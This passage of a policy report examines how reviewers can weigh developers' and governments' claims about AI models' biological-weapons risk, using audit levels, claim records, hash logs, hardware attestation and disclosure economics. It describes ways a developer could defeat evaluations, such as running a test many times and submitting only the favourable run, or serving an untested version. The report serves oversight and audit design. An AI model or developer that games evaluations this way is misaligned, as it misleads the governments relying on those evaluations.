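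A developer that used human graders and a human comparison would have to answer 23 questions about a single test. Anyone repeating the test would need some of those answers. In its report on an earlier model, o3, OpenAI used a published test of laboratory protocols but changed the questions from multiple choice to open-ended. McCaslin and colleagues accept that this can improve a test. But a government that downloaded the published version would be running a different test from OpenAI's, and might not realise it if OpenAI had not described the change.

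Asking what would prove a conclusion wrong is especially useful for higher thresholds. Under STREAM, Anthropic would have to state which results would have made it conclude that Opus 5.5 had reached CB-2, and whether it had set those criteria before the tests.

STREAM also lets a developer leave dangerous details out of the public report, give them to an independent body such as AISI, and publish a statement from that body. Reviewers would then know that someone outside the company had seen the missing material, but they would still need to ask whether that body had examined the underlying scores or only confirmed that the material existed.

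A developer could answer every STREAM question about a badly designed test, because the standard is for assessing the reporting, not the test itself. The checklist also has no question about who paid for the test. McCaslin and colleagues mention another proposal, Audit Cards, which covers more of an evaluation's circumstances, including the testers' resources and any independent review.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

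Outside scrutiny can range from a few weeks with one model to years of access to a whole company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) divides it into four AI Assurance Levels according to how much the auditor still takes on trust.

At level 1, an auditor typically spends a few weeks testing one system. The auditor can query several versions and switch some filters on and off, but takes the company's statements largely at face value. An audit at this level can reveal dangerous abilities that appear in standard tests and obvious gaps between the company's policies and its documents. The auditor would probably miss an ability that takes unusual skill to bring out, and could easily miss deliberate concealment.

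A level 2 audit takes months and relies mainly on direct evidence. The auditor repeats a sample of the company's own tests, interviews staff, reads internal records and checks that the tested model is the one customers use. This is the first level that includes what would count as a re-run result in a national assessment. The auditor still has to trust that the sample is representative and that the company is not actively deceiving anyone.

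Level 3 requires full access to every model, continuous monitoring over several years and the right to examine any part of the company. Someone other than the company pays the auditors. They would catch most concealment, but they assume that the monitoring works and that at least one auditor is honest and competent.

Level 4 should detect even a determined and well-funded attempt to cheat. Several independent teams inspect the company's buildings, hardware and records, sometimes without warning. They trust very little beyond well-studied cryptography and the assumption that nobody has invented a completely new way to cheat. Brundage and colleagues suggest that verifying an agreement between the United States and China might require this level.

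In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues called level 1 the peak of current practice. Only some very recent outside assessments reached it, and some other industries would not count even those as audits. Most outside assessments used only public information and products. When companies did give outsiders private access, it was usually under individual contracts, and the companies could strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. SecureBio's later tests of GPT-6.2 Astra look similar to level 1, because SecureBio tried several versions with the filters on and off.

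Levels 3 and 4 depend on tools and organisations that do not yet exist at the necessary scale. At level 3, auditors would need a reliable account of how a company uses its computing power, since the company could otherwise train a model without their knowledge. Brundage and colleagues consider this technically difficult. Level 4 also requires hardware that can prove what it ran, and teams that can inspect the hardware for tampering. Companies would also have to let outsiders see their most valuable secrets for years at a time.

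Brundage and colleagues thought level 2 could be ready by mid-2026, level 3 possibly by early 2027 and level 4 possibly by late 2027. The last two dates assumed that significant investment would begin soon, so reviewers should not read them as a schedule. A level 1 audit would cost roughly $300,000 to $600,000 and a level 2 audit about $1 million, with higher levels rising to several million dollars a year. A small government could afford a level 1 audit but would need the developer's agreement.

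Some of the paper's contributors work for organisations that test AI models or certify products, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, which might gain work from the audits it recommends. But the levels are still useful for describing evidence, because "an outside body tested the model" could mean anything up to level 4, and in practice it almost always means level 1 or lower.

### An invented assessment with twelve claims

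Suppose a ministry concludes that an invented model, Heron, gives novices no serious help with a biological weapon. It supports this with twelve claims.

| Claim about Heron | How the ministry got it | Does the conclusion depend on it? |
|---|---|---|
| Novices with Heron planned no better than novices with internet search | Restated | Yes |
| Filters block 98% of dangerous biology requests | Restated | Yes |
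| Heron cannot guide a novice through laboratory work even without filters | Restated | Yes |
| Experts who questioned Heron rarely found its answers useful | Restated | No |
| The developer removed some pathogen data before training | Restated | No |
| The developer banned 40 users over suspicious biology requests | Restated | No |
| The developer stores the model securely | Restated | No |
| Virologists averaged 24% on a question set | Re-analysed | No |
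| Chemists averaged 31% on another question set | Re-analysed | No |
| Heron scored 51% on the virology questions | Re-run | No |
| Heron found 60% of a set of known software flaws | Independent test | No |
| Heron failed to take over a simulated company network | Independent test | No |

Nobody outside the company checked any of the three claims that decide the conclusion. Both independent tests concern cyberattacks, so they don't show whether Heron helps novices with biology. The ministry could still truthfully report that it or another outside body had checked five of the twelve claims, or 42%.

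A reviewer can find the claims that matter by asking, for each one, whether the conclusion would still hold if the claim were false. If Heron had taken over the simulated network, the ministry would need to change its cyber findings but not its biology finding. If the filters blocked only 50% of dangerous requests, the biology finding would be in serious doubt.

The percentage also depends on how the ministry divides its claims. If it reported the two cyber tests as six separate results, the assessment would have 16 claims, nine of them checked, and the figure would rise from 42% to 56% without any more work. Reviewers should therefore ask for a record of each claim instead of a total.

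### The record for each claim

A useful record has seven entries: the claim's original source, the model version tested, who tested it, who paid for the test, what access the tester had, what data the tester saw, and the date. The table shows what the ministry might write for four of its claims if the developer had released Heron 3.2 on 20 May.

| Entry | Filters block 98% of requests | Virologists averaged 24% | Heron scored 51% | Heron failed the network test |
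|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | Restated | Re-analysed | Re-run | Independent test |
| First source | The developer's system card | The developer's file of individual scores | A contractor's report | A national institute's report |
| Model version | Not stated | None, because people took the test | Heron 3.1, filters off | Heron 3.2, filters off |
| Tester | The developer | The developer, with a recheck by the ministry | The contractor | The institute |
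| Payer | The developer | The developer for the test, the ministry for the recheck | The ministry | The government |
| Access | None | Files only | Two weeks of remote access | Six weeks of remote access |
| Data seen | One published percentage | All 30 virologists' scores | Every answer and mark | Complete logs |
| Date | Card from 20 May, test undated | Test in March, recheck in June | 8–19 April | 1 June–10 July |

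The re-run is less reassuring because the contractor tested Heron 3.1, while the public uses Heron 3.2. The developer may have changed nothing relevant to biology between the two versions, but the ministry would have to find out.

The first column has a bigger problem, because the conclusion depends on the filters and the ministry does not know which version the developer tested or when. A reviewer who read only "Filters block 98% of dangerous biology requests" would have no reason to suspect this.

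The first source should be the document where the result originally appeared. If a ministry cites an international report that took its figure from a system card, the first source is the system card. Reviewers can then see when several citations lead back to the same test, as happened when the UN panel cited the International AI Safety Report for evidence about developers.

The audits in Gujarat showed why it matters who pays. But payment does not prove bias, and a developer can also influence an unpaid tester, for instance through a right to edit the tester's summary. A ministry could note that right under "access", since the company grants it along with access.

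A ministry should record which data it saw separately from what access it had to the model. An official might have access to Heron for months but never see the scores from the developer's trial with novices. Another official who had those scores would be in a better position to re-analyse the trial, even without ever using Heron.

Twelve claims with seven entries each make 84 short entries, which would fit on a few pages. Officials would find them much easier to write during the work than a year later. Good Laboratory Practice requires laboratories to make their records during the work. Developers' public reports would supply some entries. The state laws require these reports to include some information about outside testers, and a report that followed STREAM would give the exact version and the active safeguards. But only the government can state what its officials examined.

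### How secrecy limits the record

Governments and companies have good reasons to keep test questions, model answers and intelligence secret, but much less reason to hide who ran a test, who paid for it, which version they used and when. If American officials reran a company's biology test in a classified setting, they could publish those four facts without revealing anything about pathogens. Reviewers would then know that the government had rerun the test and not just repeated the company's figure.

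Some governments may refuse even this. British ministers have declined to say which models AISI is testing, and a company might not want rivals to learn about an unreleased version. In those cases a government could give reviewers the full record in confidence and publish a shorter one, which should show that something is missing. California, New York and Illinois require developers to describe and justify their redactions as far as secrecy allows, and national governments could apply the same rule to themselves.

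Brundage and colleagues suggest handling the underlying data with a practice from company mergers, in which a "clean team" can read both companies' secrets but stays out of decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. Auditors of AI companies could work on the developer's premises or on monitored computers, then publish only their conclusions. Different auditors could see different parts of the evidence.

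Every such arrangement requires reviewers to trust one more body. If an American agency vouched for a test by an American company, foreign reviewers might reasonably suspect that the agency wanted the company to do well. A team from several countries would be more convincing, but Brundage and colleagues note that export controls may stop foreign nationals from seeing certain information, as they did in the Boeing 737 MAX review. An American assessment might have to rely on a domestic team to check its most sensitive claims, with that noted in the record.

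### How changing versions limit the record

A version number may not fully identify what somebody tested. Brundage and colleagues use the term "configuration drift" for changes to the setup around a model rather than to the model itself. A developer can adjust a filter, add a search tool, rewrite the model's standing instructions or send some users' requests to a different model. Any of these can change the risk. Anthropic made this kind of change when it loosened Fable 5's biology filters.

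A developer may also have several versions in use at once. Brundage and colleagues warn that an auditor could find the main public product well controlled but miss a riskier version that the company uses internally or built for one customer. The finding would be true but misleading. A national assessment should therefore list the versions that the government knows about but has not tested.

The state laws help only partly. They require a developer to publish new summaries when it substantially modifies a model, but the developer's own safety framework describes how it decides what counts as substantial. A reviewer therefore can't assume that every important change will lead to new summaries.

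Auditors can compare how the tested model and the public model behave to check whether they are the same. Suppose the tested version of Heron gives a particular answer to a harmless prompt 70% of the time, and the public version gives it 50% of the time. With 200 answers from each, chance would almost never produce so large a gap, so the auditor could conclude that something had changed. Matching behavior is weaker evidence that the versions are the same, because they could match on thousands of harmless prompts and still respond differently to a rare question about a pathogen.

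Brundage and colleagues want each audit finding to list the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse automatically when one of them changes. The ministry could mark its claim about Heron's filters "valid until the developer changes the biology filters". This works only if the developer has to tell the ministry about the change. Otherwise, the ministry could set a short expiry date and check again.

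### What technical proof can establish

A reviewer who reads a ministry's signed record still has to trust that whoever wrote it was honest. Cryptography and specialised hardware could reduce the need for that trust by letting a computer produce evidence of what it ran.

The simplest tool is a cryptographic hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file. Changing the file even slightly produces a different code. Before a test, a developer could publish the hashes of its model, test questions and pass mark without revealing the questions. If it later showed the files to an inspector, the inspector could recalculate the hashes and confirm that nobody had replaced the model or moved the pass mark after seeing the results.

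Hashes can also protect a log of the test. Each entry includes the hash of the entry before it, so anyone who deletes or alters an old entry breaks the chain from that point on. A developer who controls the whole log could still rebuild it from the start. If the developer regularly sent the latest hash to an outsider, the outsider could detect this because the rebuilt log would no longer match the hashes already sent.

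Hardware attestation adds evidence about which software a computer ran. A chip with a secret key from its manufacturer measures the software it has loaded and signs the measurement. If that software also records hashes of the model, questions and answers, a reviewer can check which model and test program produced a given set of answers. Some chips also have secure enclaves, protected areas that even the computer's owner should not be able to read. A government could use an enclave to test a company's model without revealing its questions to the company or gaining access to the model itself.

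Early trials suggest that this can work on a small scale. Brundage and colleagues report that OpenMined, which develops privacy software, has tried such mutually protected evaluations with Anthropic and AISI on Nvidia chips. The trials used only small systems that were not in commercial use, so they do not show that the method is ready for the largest models.

Even perfect proof that a test took place would not reveal other tests that the developer chose not to show. Suppose each run of a test has a one-in-five chance of scoring below the developer's danger threshold. A developer that ran the test ten times would have an 89% chance of getting at least one reassuring score, and could then submit genuine proof of that run alone. To prevent this, reviewers would need a log of every run and some way to know that the company had no computers outside the log. So at the highest levels, Brundage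 and colleagues combine these proofs with an account of all the company's computing power.

The proof would also apply only to the model file that the chip loaded. Customers might be using a different one unless the company's public servers produced the same kind of evidence. The hardware could be compromised too. At level 4, auditors would destroy samples of it to look for tampering, but Brundage and colleagues accept that an unknown weakness in the cryptography could still defeat them.

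None of these tools can show that a test measures the right thing, and neither can Good Laboratory Practice. A chip could prove that Heron gave particular answers to the virology questions, but not that the testers had tried hard enough to bring out its abilities. In an uplift trial, the chip could record what the participants typed and what the model replied. Somebody would still have to confirm that the participants were novices, that nobody in the internet group had used another chatbot at home, and that the laboratory cultures grew as reported.

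## How reviewers can weigh claims that nobody else has checked

A claim that a ministry has copied from a system card is still evidence, because the developer's test may have been sound. Reviewers have to decide how much weight to give the claim, and what to do if it is too weak to support the ministry's conclusion.

### Why repetition adds no evidence

Suppose, purely for illustration, that reviewers start by assuming a 10% chance that a model gives novices serious uplift. The developer then runs a test that finds no serious uplift 90% of the time when the model gives none, and 30% of the time when the model does give serious uplift.

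Of 1,000 models like this one, about 100 would give serious uplift, and the test would wrongly clear 30 of them. It would correctly clear 810 of the other 900. Of the 840 models cleared, 30 would give serious uplift, so a model that passes has about a 3.6% chance of doing so.

If ten governments restate a reassuring result, the chance that the model is dangerous is still 3.6%. A ministry that copies system cards would have repeated that result for any of the 840 models, including the 30 dangerous ones, so its report doesn't help distinguish the dangerous models from the safe ones.

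A dangerous model is a third as likely as a safe one to pass (30% against 90%), so each independent pass would cut the odds of serious uplift to a third of their previous value. Reviewers who mistook the ten reports for ten independent tests would apply that reduction ten times. Starting from odds of 1 to 9, they would reach 1 to 531,441, a chance of about 0.0002%, which is about 19,000 times lower than the evidence justified.

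| What the reviewers have | Odds of serious uplift | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| The developer's test, which finds no serious uplift | 1 to 27 | 3.6% |
| The same test and ten governments that restate it | 1 to 27 | 3.6% |
| The developer's test and an independent test that agrees | 1 to 81 | 1.2% |
| The developer's test and an independent test that disagrees | 7 to 27 | 21% |
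| Ten restatements that the reviewers mistake for ten tests | 1 to 531,441 | 0.0002% |

An independent test as good as the developer's is worth having because its result could differ, which can't happen when an assessment copies the developer's system card. The test would find serious uplift in 70% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, so such a finding would multiply the odds that a model is dangerous by seven.

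News coverage of the White House's reported request to keep new models from AISI shows the same problem. Kelly, CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* and Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* all relayed Politico's story, so all three rest on the same two unnamed sources. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* says a British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg, which adds evidence unless that official was one of Politico's sources.

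A ministry can add a little evidence by reading a system card critically. Suppose its experts catch one in five of the wrongly cleared models and never reject a correct result. The ministry would then repeat the developers' results for 24 dangerous models and 810 safe ones, which lowers the chance that a model it reports as cleared is dangerous to 2.9%. Reviewers can give credit for this only if the ministry explains what its experts looked at.

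Reviewers will rarely know how often a developer's test misses dangerous models, but the chance that a model is dangerous after passing depends heavily on that rate. If the test missed 60% of dangerous models instead of 30%, that chance would be 6.9%. If it missed 90%, dangerous and safe models would pass equally often, and the chance would stay at 10%, the same as before the test. A small uplift trial can be almost as uninformative. Active Site's laboratory trial could have missed a near doubling of the novices' completion rate, so its main result should reassure reviewers only slightly.

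### Tests that share questions or methods

Many tests are neither copies of each other nor fully independent, because they share questions or methods.

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, worked out how much such overlap costs. If *n* sources each estimate the same quantity, and the errors of every pair have a correlation of *r*, together they are worth this many independent sources:

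*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

A correlation of 0 means the sources' errors are unrelated, and 1 means the sources always make the same error. Ten sources whose errors correlate at 0.8 are equivalent to 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.8), or about 1.2, independent sources. A hundred would still be equivalent to less than 1.25, the upper limit at that correlation, however many sources there are.

The formula comes from averaging the estimates. If one estimate's error has variance *v* (a measure of how widely errors spread), averaging *n* independent estimates reduces the variance to *v*/*n*, because high and low errors partly cancel. Errors that the sources share do not cancel, so the average of correlated estimates has a variance of *v*(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. The formula gives the number of independent estimates whose average would have the same variance.

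It assumes that the errors follow a joint normal distribution (a bell curve extended to several sources), that every source is equally precise and correct on average, and that every pair of sources has the same correlation, which the reviewers know. It applies to numerical estimates, such as the size of an uplift, so reviewers cannot use its answer directly in the pass-or-fail example.

For AI, the most doubtful assumption is that sources are correct on average. Developers and institutes both warn that their tests may understate what a model can do. If all the tests err in the same direction, even 1.2 is too generous.

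Two tests correlated at 0.2 provide about as much evidence as 1.7 independent tests, more than ten tests correlated at 0.8 provide. Reviewers with a fixed budget would therefore do better to pay for one test with a different design, such as a laboratory trial to complement a set of questions, than for many versions of the existing test.

Reviewers would have to estimate the correlation themselves. *Combining Overlapping Information* (Clemen, 1987) studies experts whose opinions depend on each other because they share information, which is the usual problem with official reports. The record for each claim helps with the estimate. Two reports with the same original source have a correlation of 1 on that claim, while two tests that use the same questions on different versions of the model have a lower correlation.

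### When silence should count against a developer

Reviewers also have to interpret missing results. Economists studied a similar problem in 1981, asking what buyers should conclude when a seller omits information about a product.

*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) describes a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product. He can hide any of them but cannot lie, disclosure costs him nothing, and the buyer can tell when he is hiding something. Milgrom proved that the buyer will then assume anything hidden is unfavourable, so the salesman does best to disclose everything that matters to the buyer.

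*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) explains the reasoning with a box that holds between zero and 100 apples. The seller knows how many there are and cannot lie about it. If he says there are at least six, the buyer should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said "at least seven" and charged more. If he says nothing, the buyer should assume the box is empty.

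The same reasoning could apply to a developer's biology filters. A developer whose filters block 98% of dangerous requests would want to publish the figure. A developer whose filters block 90% would then publish too, so that nobody mistook it for one whose filters block only 50%. Eventually only the developer with the worst filters would have any reason to withhold its figure.

But this works only if reviewers know that the developer has a result. Suppose developers publish good results from the earlier test and hide bad ones. If reviewers know that a silent developer ran the test, they can infer that the result was bad. Of 1,000 models, 70 dangerous ones and 90 safe ones would get a bad result, so the chance of serious uplift rises from 10% to 44%.

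If reviewers think that only half of developers ran the test, the chance rises to just 15%, because most of those that report nothing have no bad result to hide. If a developer withholds all its results for security reasons, its silence is not evidence about the model, and the chance stays at 10%. Milgrom mentioned the case where the buyer cannot verify how much data the salesman has, but left it for others to explore.

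When a developer hasn't published a test result, reviewers should count that heavily against the developer if they know the test took place and the developer could have published the result safely. They should give the omission little weight if the developer may not have run the test, or if a contract or a government prevents publication.

Reviewers should not count secrecy about dangerous details against a claim. In ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's AI safety institute advises evaluators to withhold weapons-related questions and answers, jailbreak methods, and test material that could end up in a model's training data. It says they should still describe how they built and validated a dataset, and can invent harmless examples of its questions. Under this advice, a developer should withhold a pathogen question but still disclose the number of questions.

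Grossman's argument also applies only to claims that somebody can easily check afterwards. Anyone can count apples, but he points out that a patient cannot verify a doctor's claim to be "the best ulcer doctor in the world". A system card's claim that a model gives "no meaningful help" is similarly hard to verify, while "the filters blocked 490 of 500 requests" is much easier to check.

Grossman suggests that when quality is hard to check, a seller can guarantee against something visible, such as a car breaking down. A guarantee that applied only after a biological attack would come too late. A developer could instead promise to restrict its model if an outside tester got more than a certain share of dangerous requests past the filters. If it refused to make any such promise, reviewers could reasonably ask why.

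Milgrom also considered a buyer who has time to review only some of the data. The salesman then reports the most favourable results, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one reported. If a ministry's assessment includes five of a developer's 40 results, reviewers should assume, until they see the other 35, that the developer or the ministry chose the five most favourable.

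*Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1985) shows that a seller might choose not to test its product only when the law requires it to disclose the results. If sellers are free to hide bad results, buyers suspect any seller who stays silent, so sellers have a reason to test and publish. Under mandatory disclosure, silence means only that a seller has not tested, so sellers can avoid publishing bad results by not testing. A law that makes developers publish the results of their weapons-risk tests should therefore also require them to run the tests.

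Sellers can also choose tests that reveal little. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) found that when sellers choose which information to provide, simple pass-or-fail tests are likely to dominate the market. A developer that reports only that its model is below a threshold gives a pass-or-fail result. Reviewers could ask for the score and the threshold, which would show whether the model passed easily.

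People are often less suspicious than these theories predict. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports experiments in which participants with private information disclosed what was favourable and hid what was not. Many recipients were not sceptical enough about what was missing unless they got repeated feedback. International reviewers might see a country's assessment once a year and never learn what it left out, so they would get very little feedback. A standard list of expected tests would at least make the gaps easy to see.

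### Choosing what to do about an unchecked claim

Whether a 3.6% chance of serious uplift is low enough depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. Suppose that wrongly reassuring governments about a dangerous model would do 50 times as much harm as imposing needless precautions on a safe one. Reviewers should then endorse a reassuring finding only if the chance of serious uplift is below 1 in 51, or about 2%. The developer's test alone would not be enough, but adding an independent test with the same result would be. If false reassurance were only ten times as harmful as needless precautions, the limit would be about 9%, and reviewers could rely on the developer's test.

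Reviewers can use a calculation like this to decide whether more evidence is worth paying for. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that INESIA, the French testing institute, recommends a similar approach for evaluators with limited resources. They should first establish what decision their work will inform and which results would change the next step.

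| Option | Likely cost | What it can add |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the claim and label it | Hours of staff time | No new evidence, but readers learn where the claim came from |
| Withhold a conclusion | Very little for the reviewers, but governments get no guidance | No new evidence |
| Question the developer | Days or weeks of staff time | Missing details and perhaps the underlying data |
| Ask for a re-run | Days for a question set, about $1 million for a broad audit | A check for mistakes and false reporting |
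| Use another state's test | Little for the reviewers, because the other state has paid | Possibly an independent test |
| Commission a joint test | Months of work by several institutes | An independent test that no single state controls |

### Labelling a claim or withholding a conclusion

Reviewers can reasonably accept and label a claim when the conclusion does not depend on it, as with many of the restated claims about the invented model Heron. ISED proposes that evaluators report a test's purpose, method, exact model and settings, uncertainty, and any conflicts of interest. A ministry could add most of this information to a restated claim in two or three sentences.

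The uncertainty in a test score is easy to leave out and often matters. ISED gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. If evaluators repeated the test with similar questions, the score could plausibly be anywhere from 74% to 89%, so a second model that scored 87% might be no better.

The biggest weakness of labels is that they get lost when somebody quotes the claim. A newspaper or another ministry might repeat "the model gives no serious help" and leave out the note that only the developer had tested it. Reviewers cannot prevent this, but they can make it less likely by putting the source in the sentence itself, as in "Anthropic reports that its own tests found no serious help".

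Withholding a conclusion is more cautious, and experienced reviewers do it. The Boeing 737 MAX review made no finding on maintenance because its team had no maintenance expert, and AISI declined to say whether Claude Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended network. But a state or developer that expected a bad finding could prevent it by supplying too little evidence. Governments might also read "no conclusion" as "no problem".

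Reviewers could reduce both risks by naming the missing evidence and recommending precautions until they receive it. OpenAI already takes a similar approach at its lower threshold for biology. A state would then have a reason to supply the evidence, because it could no longer avoid the precautions by staying silent.

### Questioning the developer and asking for a re-run

When a developer hasn't reported something, asking directly is often the quickest way to find out why. If reviewers ask whether the developer ran an uplift trial on the released version, a "yes" without results would justify much more suspicion than the original omission did, while a "no" would mean that the evidence doesn't exist. Reviewers could take many of their other questions from the checklist in STREAM.

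Developers sometimes answer outsiders' questions, as OpenAI did in the Future of Life Institute's survey. The main objection to relying on their answers is that developers have the most to gain from a reassuring finding. Reviewers should therefore prefer questions whose answers they can check against a log or a file of scores. They would also need the state to approve, or at least tolerate, their contacting the company.

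Re-running the company's evaluation would show whether it had made a mistake or misreported its result. The re-run could be part of a level 2 audit, which would cost about $1 million. Repeating a single set of questions, as CAISI did for DeepSeek V4 Pro, would cost far less.

A re-run usually repeats the flaws in the original design. If the errors in the two runs had a correlation of 0.8, the runs together would provide only about as much evidence as 1.1 independent tests. Reviewers should therefore ask for a re-run when they doubt that the developer ran the test properly, and for a different test when they doubt that the original measures weapons risk at all.

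Re-running a developer's tests also requires access to a closed model, and both the developer and the reviewer have secrets to protect. *Position* (2025), a paper on the external evaluation of proprietary AI systems, argues that such tests can be effective only if they protect both sides' privacy, and explores using cryptography and specialised hardware to do so. Small trials with Anthropic and AISI suggest this approach can work, but reviewers who need an answer this year would still have to rely on contracts and secure rooms.

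### Relying on another state's test

When several governments cite AISI, they get a test by a body that does not sell the model, at almost no cost. This may be the best evidence a small country can get. But each government now depends on one state instead of a company, and ten countries that cite the same AISI test are all relying on a single test.

A government that tests models may have a stake in the result, as Britain does with the companies that support its biosecurity lab. It may also lose access to the models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, consider AISI highly effective but warn that its way of working, which relies on seeing models before release, has been under threat.

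Mint reported that in September 2026 the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the new models. This is understandable, since the models might be able to attack the government's networks. It also meant that a country relying on AISI's tests was indirectly relying on Washington.

Henry de Zoete, AISI's director at the time, told a parliamentary committee that the institute could still "test a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps". Those tests help a government learn what the best models can do in general, but they do not help reviewers weigh a claim about a particular model that AISI never received.

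Governments can rely on a foreign test more safely if they see how it worked. ISED suggests giving different levels of detail to the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the developer. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, argues that the British and American institutes should share some categories of information with the international network, withhold others, and decide on the rest case by case.

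Britain's agreement with Australia also provides for staff exchanges, according to IT Pro's *UK and Australia agree to work more closely on AI security*. An Australian official who had worked on a test in London could judge its weaknesses much better than one who had only read the report. The testing state still decides who sees this information, so reviewers from a country that Britain distrusts might get only the public summary.

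### Joint tests

A joint test by several institutes would reduce dependence on any one state. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has already run three joint exercises. Its members are institutes from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

The network held its first exercise in November 2024. The second, in February 2025, tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australia's Department of Industry, 2025). The network published the results of the third at a meeting in Vancouver in July 2025, according to *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (European Commission, 2025).

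UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes the third and largest exercise, which tested AI agents in two strands. Singapore led the strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, with about 1,500 tasks in nine languages. Britain led the strand on cyberattacks, in which British, Australian and EU testers ran two freely available models on two public benchmarks. They agreed on common settings, including ten attempts at each task, and then each team varied different settings to see what changed. Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped Australia and the EU read the records of the runs.

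The participants found that, in the cyber strand, faults in the virtual computers affected 13–40% of the tasks that the models failed, so the scores may have been too low. Doubling the token limit produced almost no extra successes, but UK AISI warned that this might not hold for stronger models. It later found large gains from higher limits in its own tests.

In Singapore's strand, the two AI models that graded the agents' behaviour disagreed with human graders about 23% and 28% of the time, and were too lenient in most languages. This also matters for weapons tests, because AISI has used AI models to score biology protocols.

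These exercises show that institutes from many countries can divide up a test and agree on how to run it, but not that they could jointly test how much a closed model could help with biological weapons. The main purpose was to improve methods, not to assess particular models, and the participants left the models' names out of the published summary. No strand covered biology, and the participant list did not include the United States.

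AISI and CAISI's joint assessment of Kimi K3's cyber abilities came closer to what reviewers need. But Kimi K3 is a Chinese model, so neither institute had to ask an American company to supply a model to a foreign government.

The strongest objection to a joint biology test is that it would be slow. The developer would have to approve every participant, export controls might exclude some of them, and each institute would need staff with security clearances. The developer might release another model before the test was finished. The institutes might also settle on one design acceptable to every member, and its flaws would affect all their results.

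Reviewers could partly solve this by commissioning two smaller tests with different designs. One institute might run expert red-teaming while another repeated an uplift trial, and both could report separately before comparing results. The network's July 2026 guidance would help them prepare, since it covers comparable settings and scoring as well as how to get the best performance from a model.

A joint test would therefore make most sense for the few claims each year where a mistake could affect many countries and the existing evidence comes from a single company. For most other claims, reviewers would have to rely on a label and some questions.

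### What a state adds when it restates a company's results

A ministry that has only the developer's evidence about a model can still improve on the system card's risk assessment, because weapons risk also depends on things the company doesn't know or control.

Threat intelligence is the most obvious contribution, since a security service may know whether any group is trying to build a weapon. AISI works with Britain's security agencies to identify and prepare for emerging threats, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. Intelligence can occasionally also be direct evidence about the model. If police found that a group had used the model to solve a problem that had previously stopped it, that case might tell reviewers more than another set of test questions.

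Foreign reviewers usually cannot check intelligence, so a government could use it to make a weak finding look stronger. Reviewers can ask the government to separate claims based on intelligence from claims based on the developer's tests. For example, the statement "We know of no group seeking such a weapon" may be true and important, but it doesn't make the developer's test more reliable.

Control of materials is easier to verify, because reviewers can read the rules and ask for inspection records without seeing the model. Suppose ministries in two countries correctly cite the same result from the same model's system card. One country requires suppliers to screen orders for synthetic DNA, and inspectors find that this stops four out of five suspicious orders. The other has no screening. If everything else were equal, a would-be attacker who needed such an order would be five times as likely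 to get it in the second country. The two ministries could therefore justifiably reach different conclusions about their own risk.

States also have enforcement powers. Police can search a suspect's laboratory, prosecutors can bring charges, and customs officers can stop a shipment. A company can close an account, but the user may move to another model. Some authorities, such as the European Commission, can also act against the developer. An assessment that relies on a company's promise to keep its filters on should therefore explain what the government could do if the company switched them off.

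A state has legal responsibilities that it cannot pass to a developer. The Biological Weapons Convention requires each member to prohibit and prevent the development of biological weapons on its territory. UN Security Council Resolution 1540, from 2004, requires every state to have and enforce laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other non-state groups, and to control related materials. These duties apply whether or not the government has tested any AI model.

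Legal responsibility for a restated result gives reviewers somebody to hold accountable, though it does not make the result more accurate. Reviewers can ask which ministry has adopted the result, what that ministry would do if the result proved wrong, and who has to revise it when the developer changes the model.
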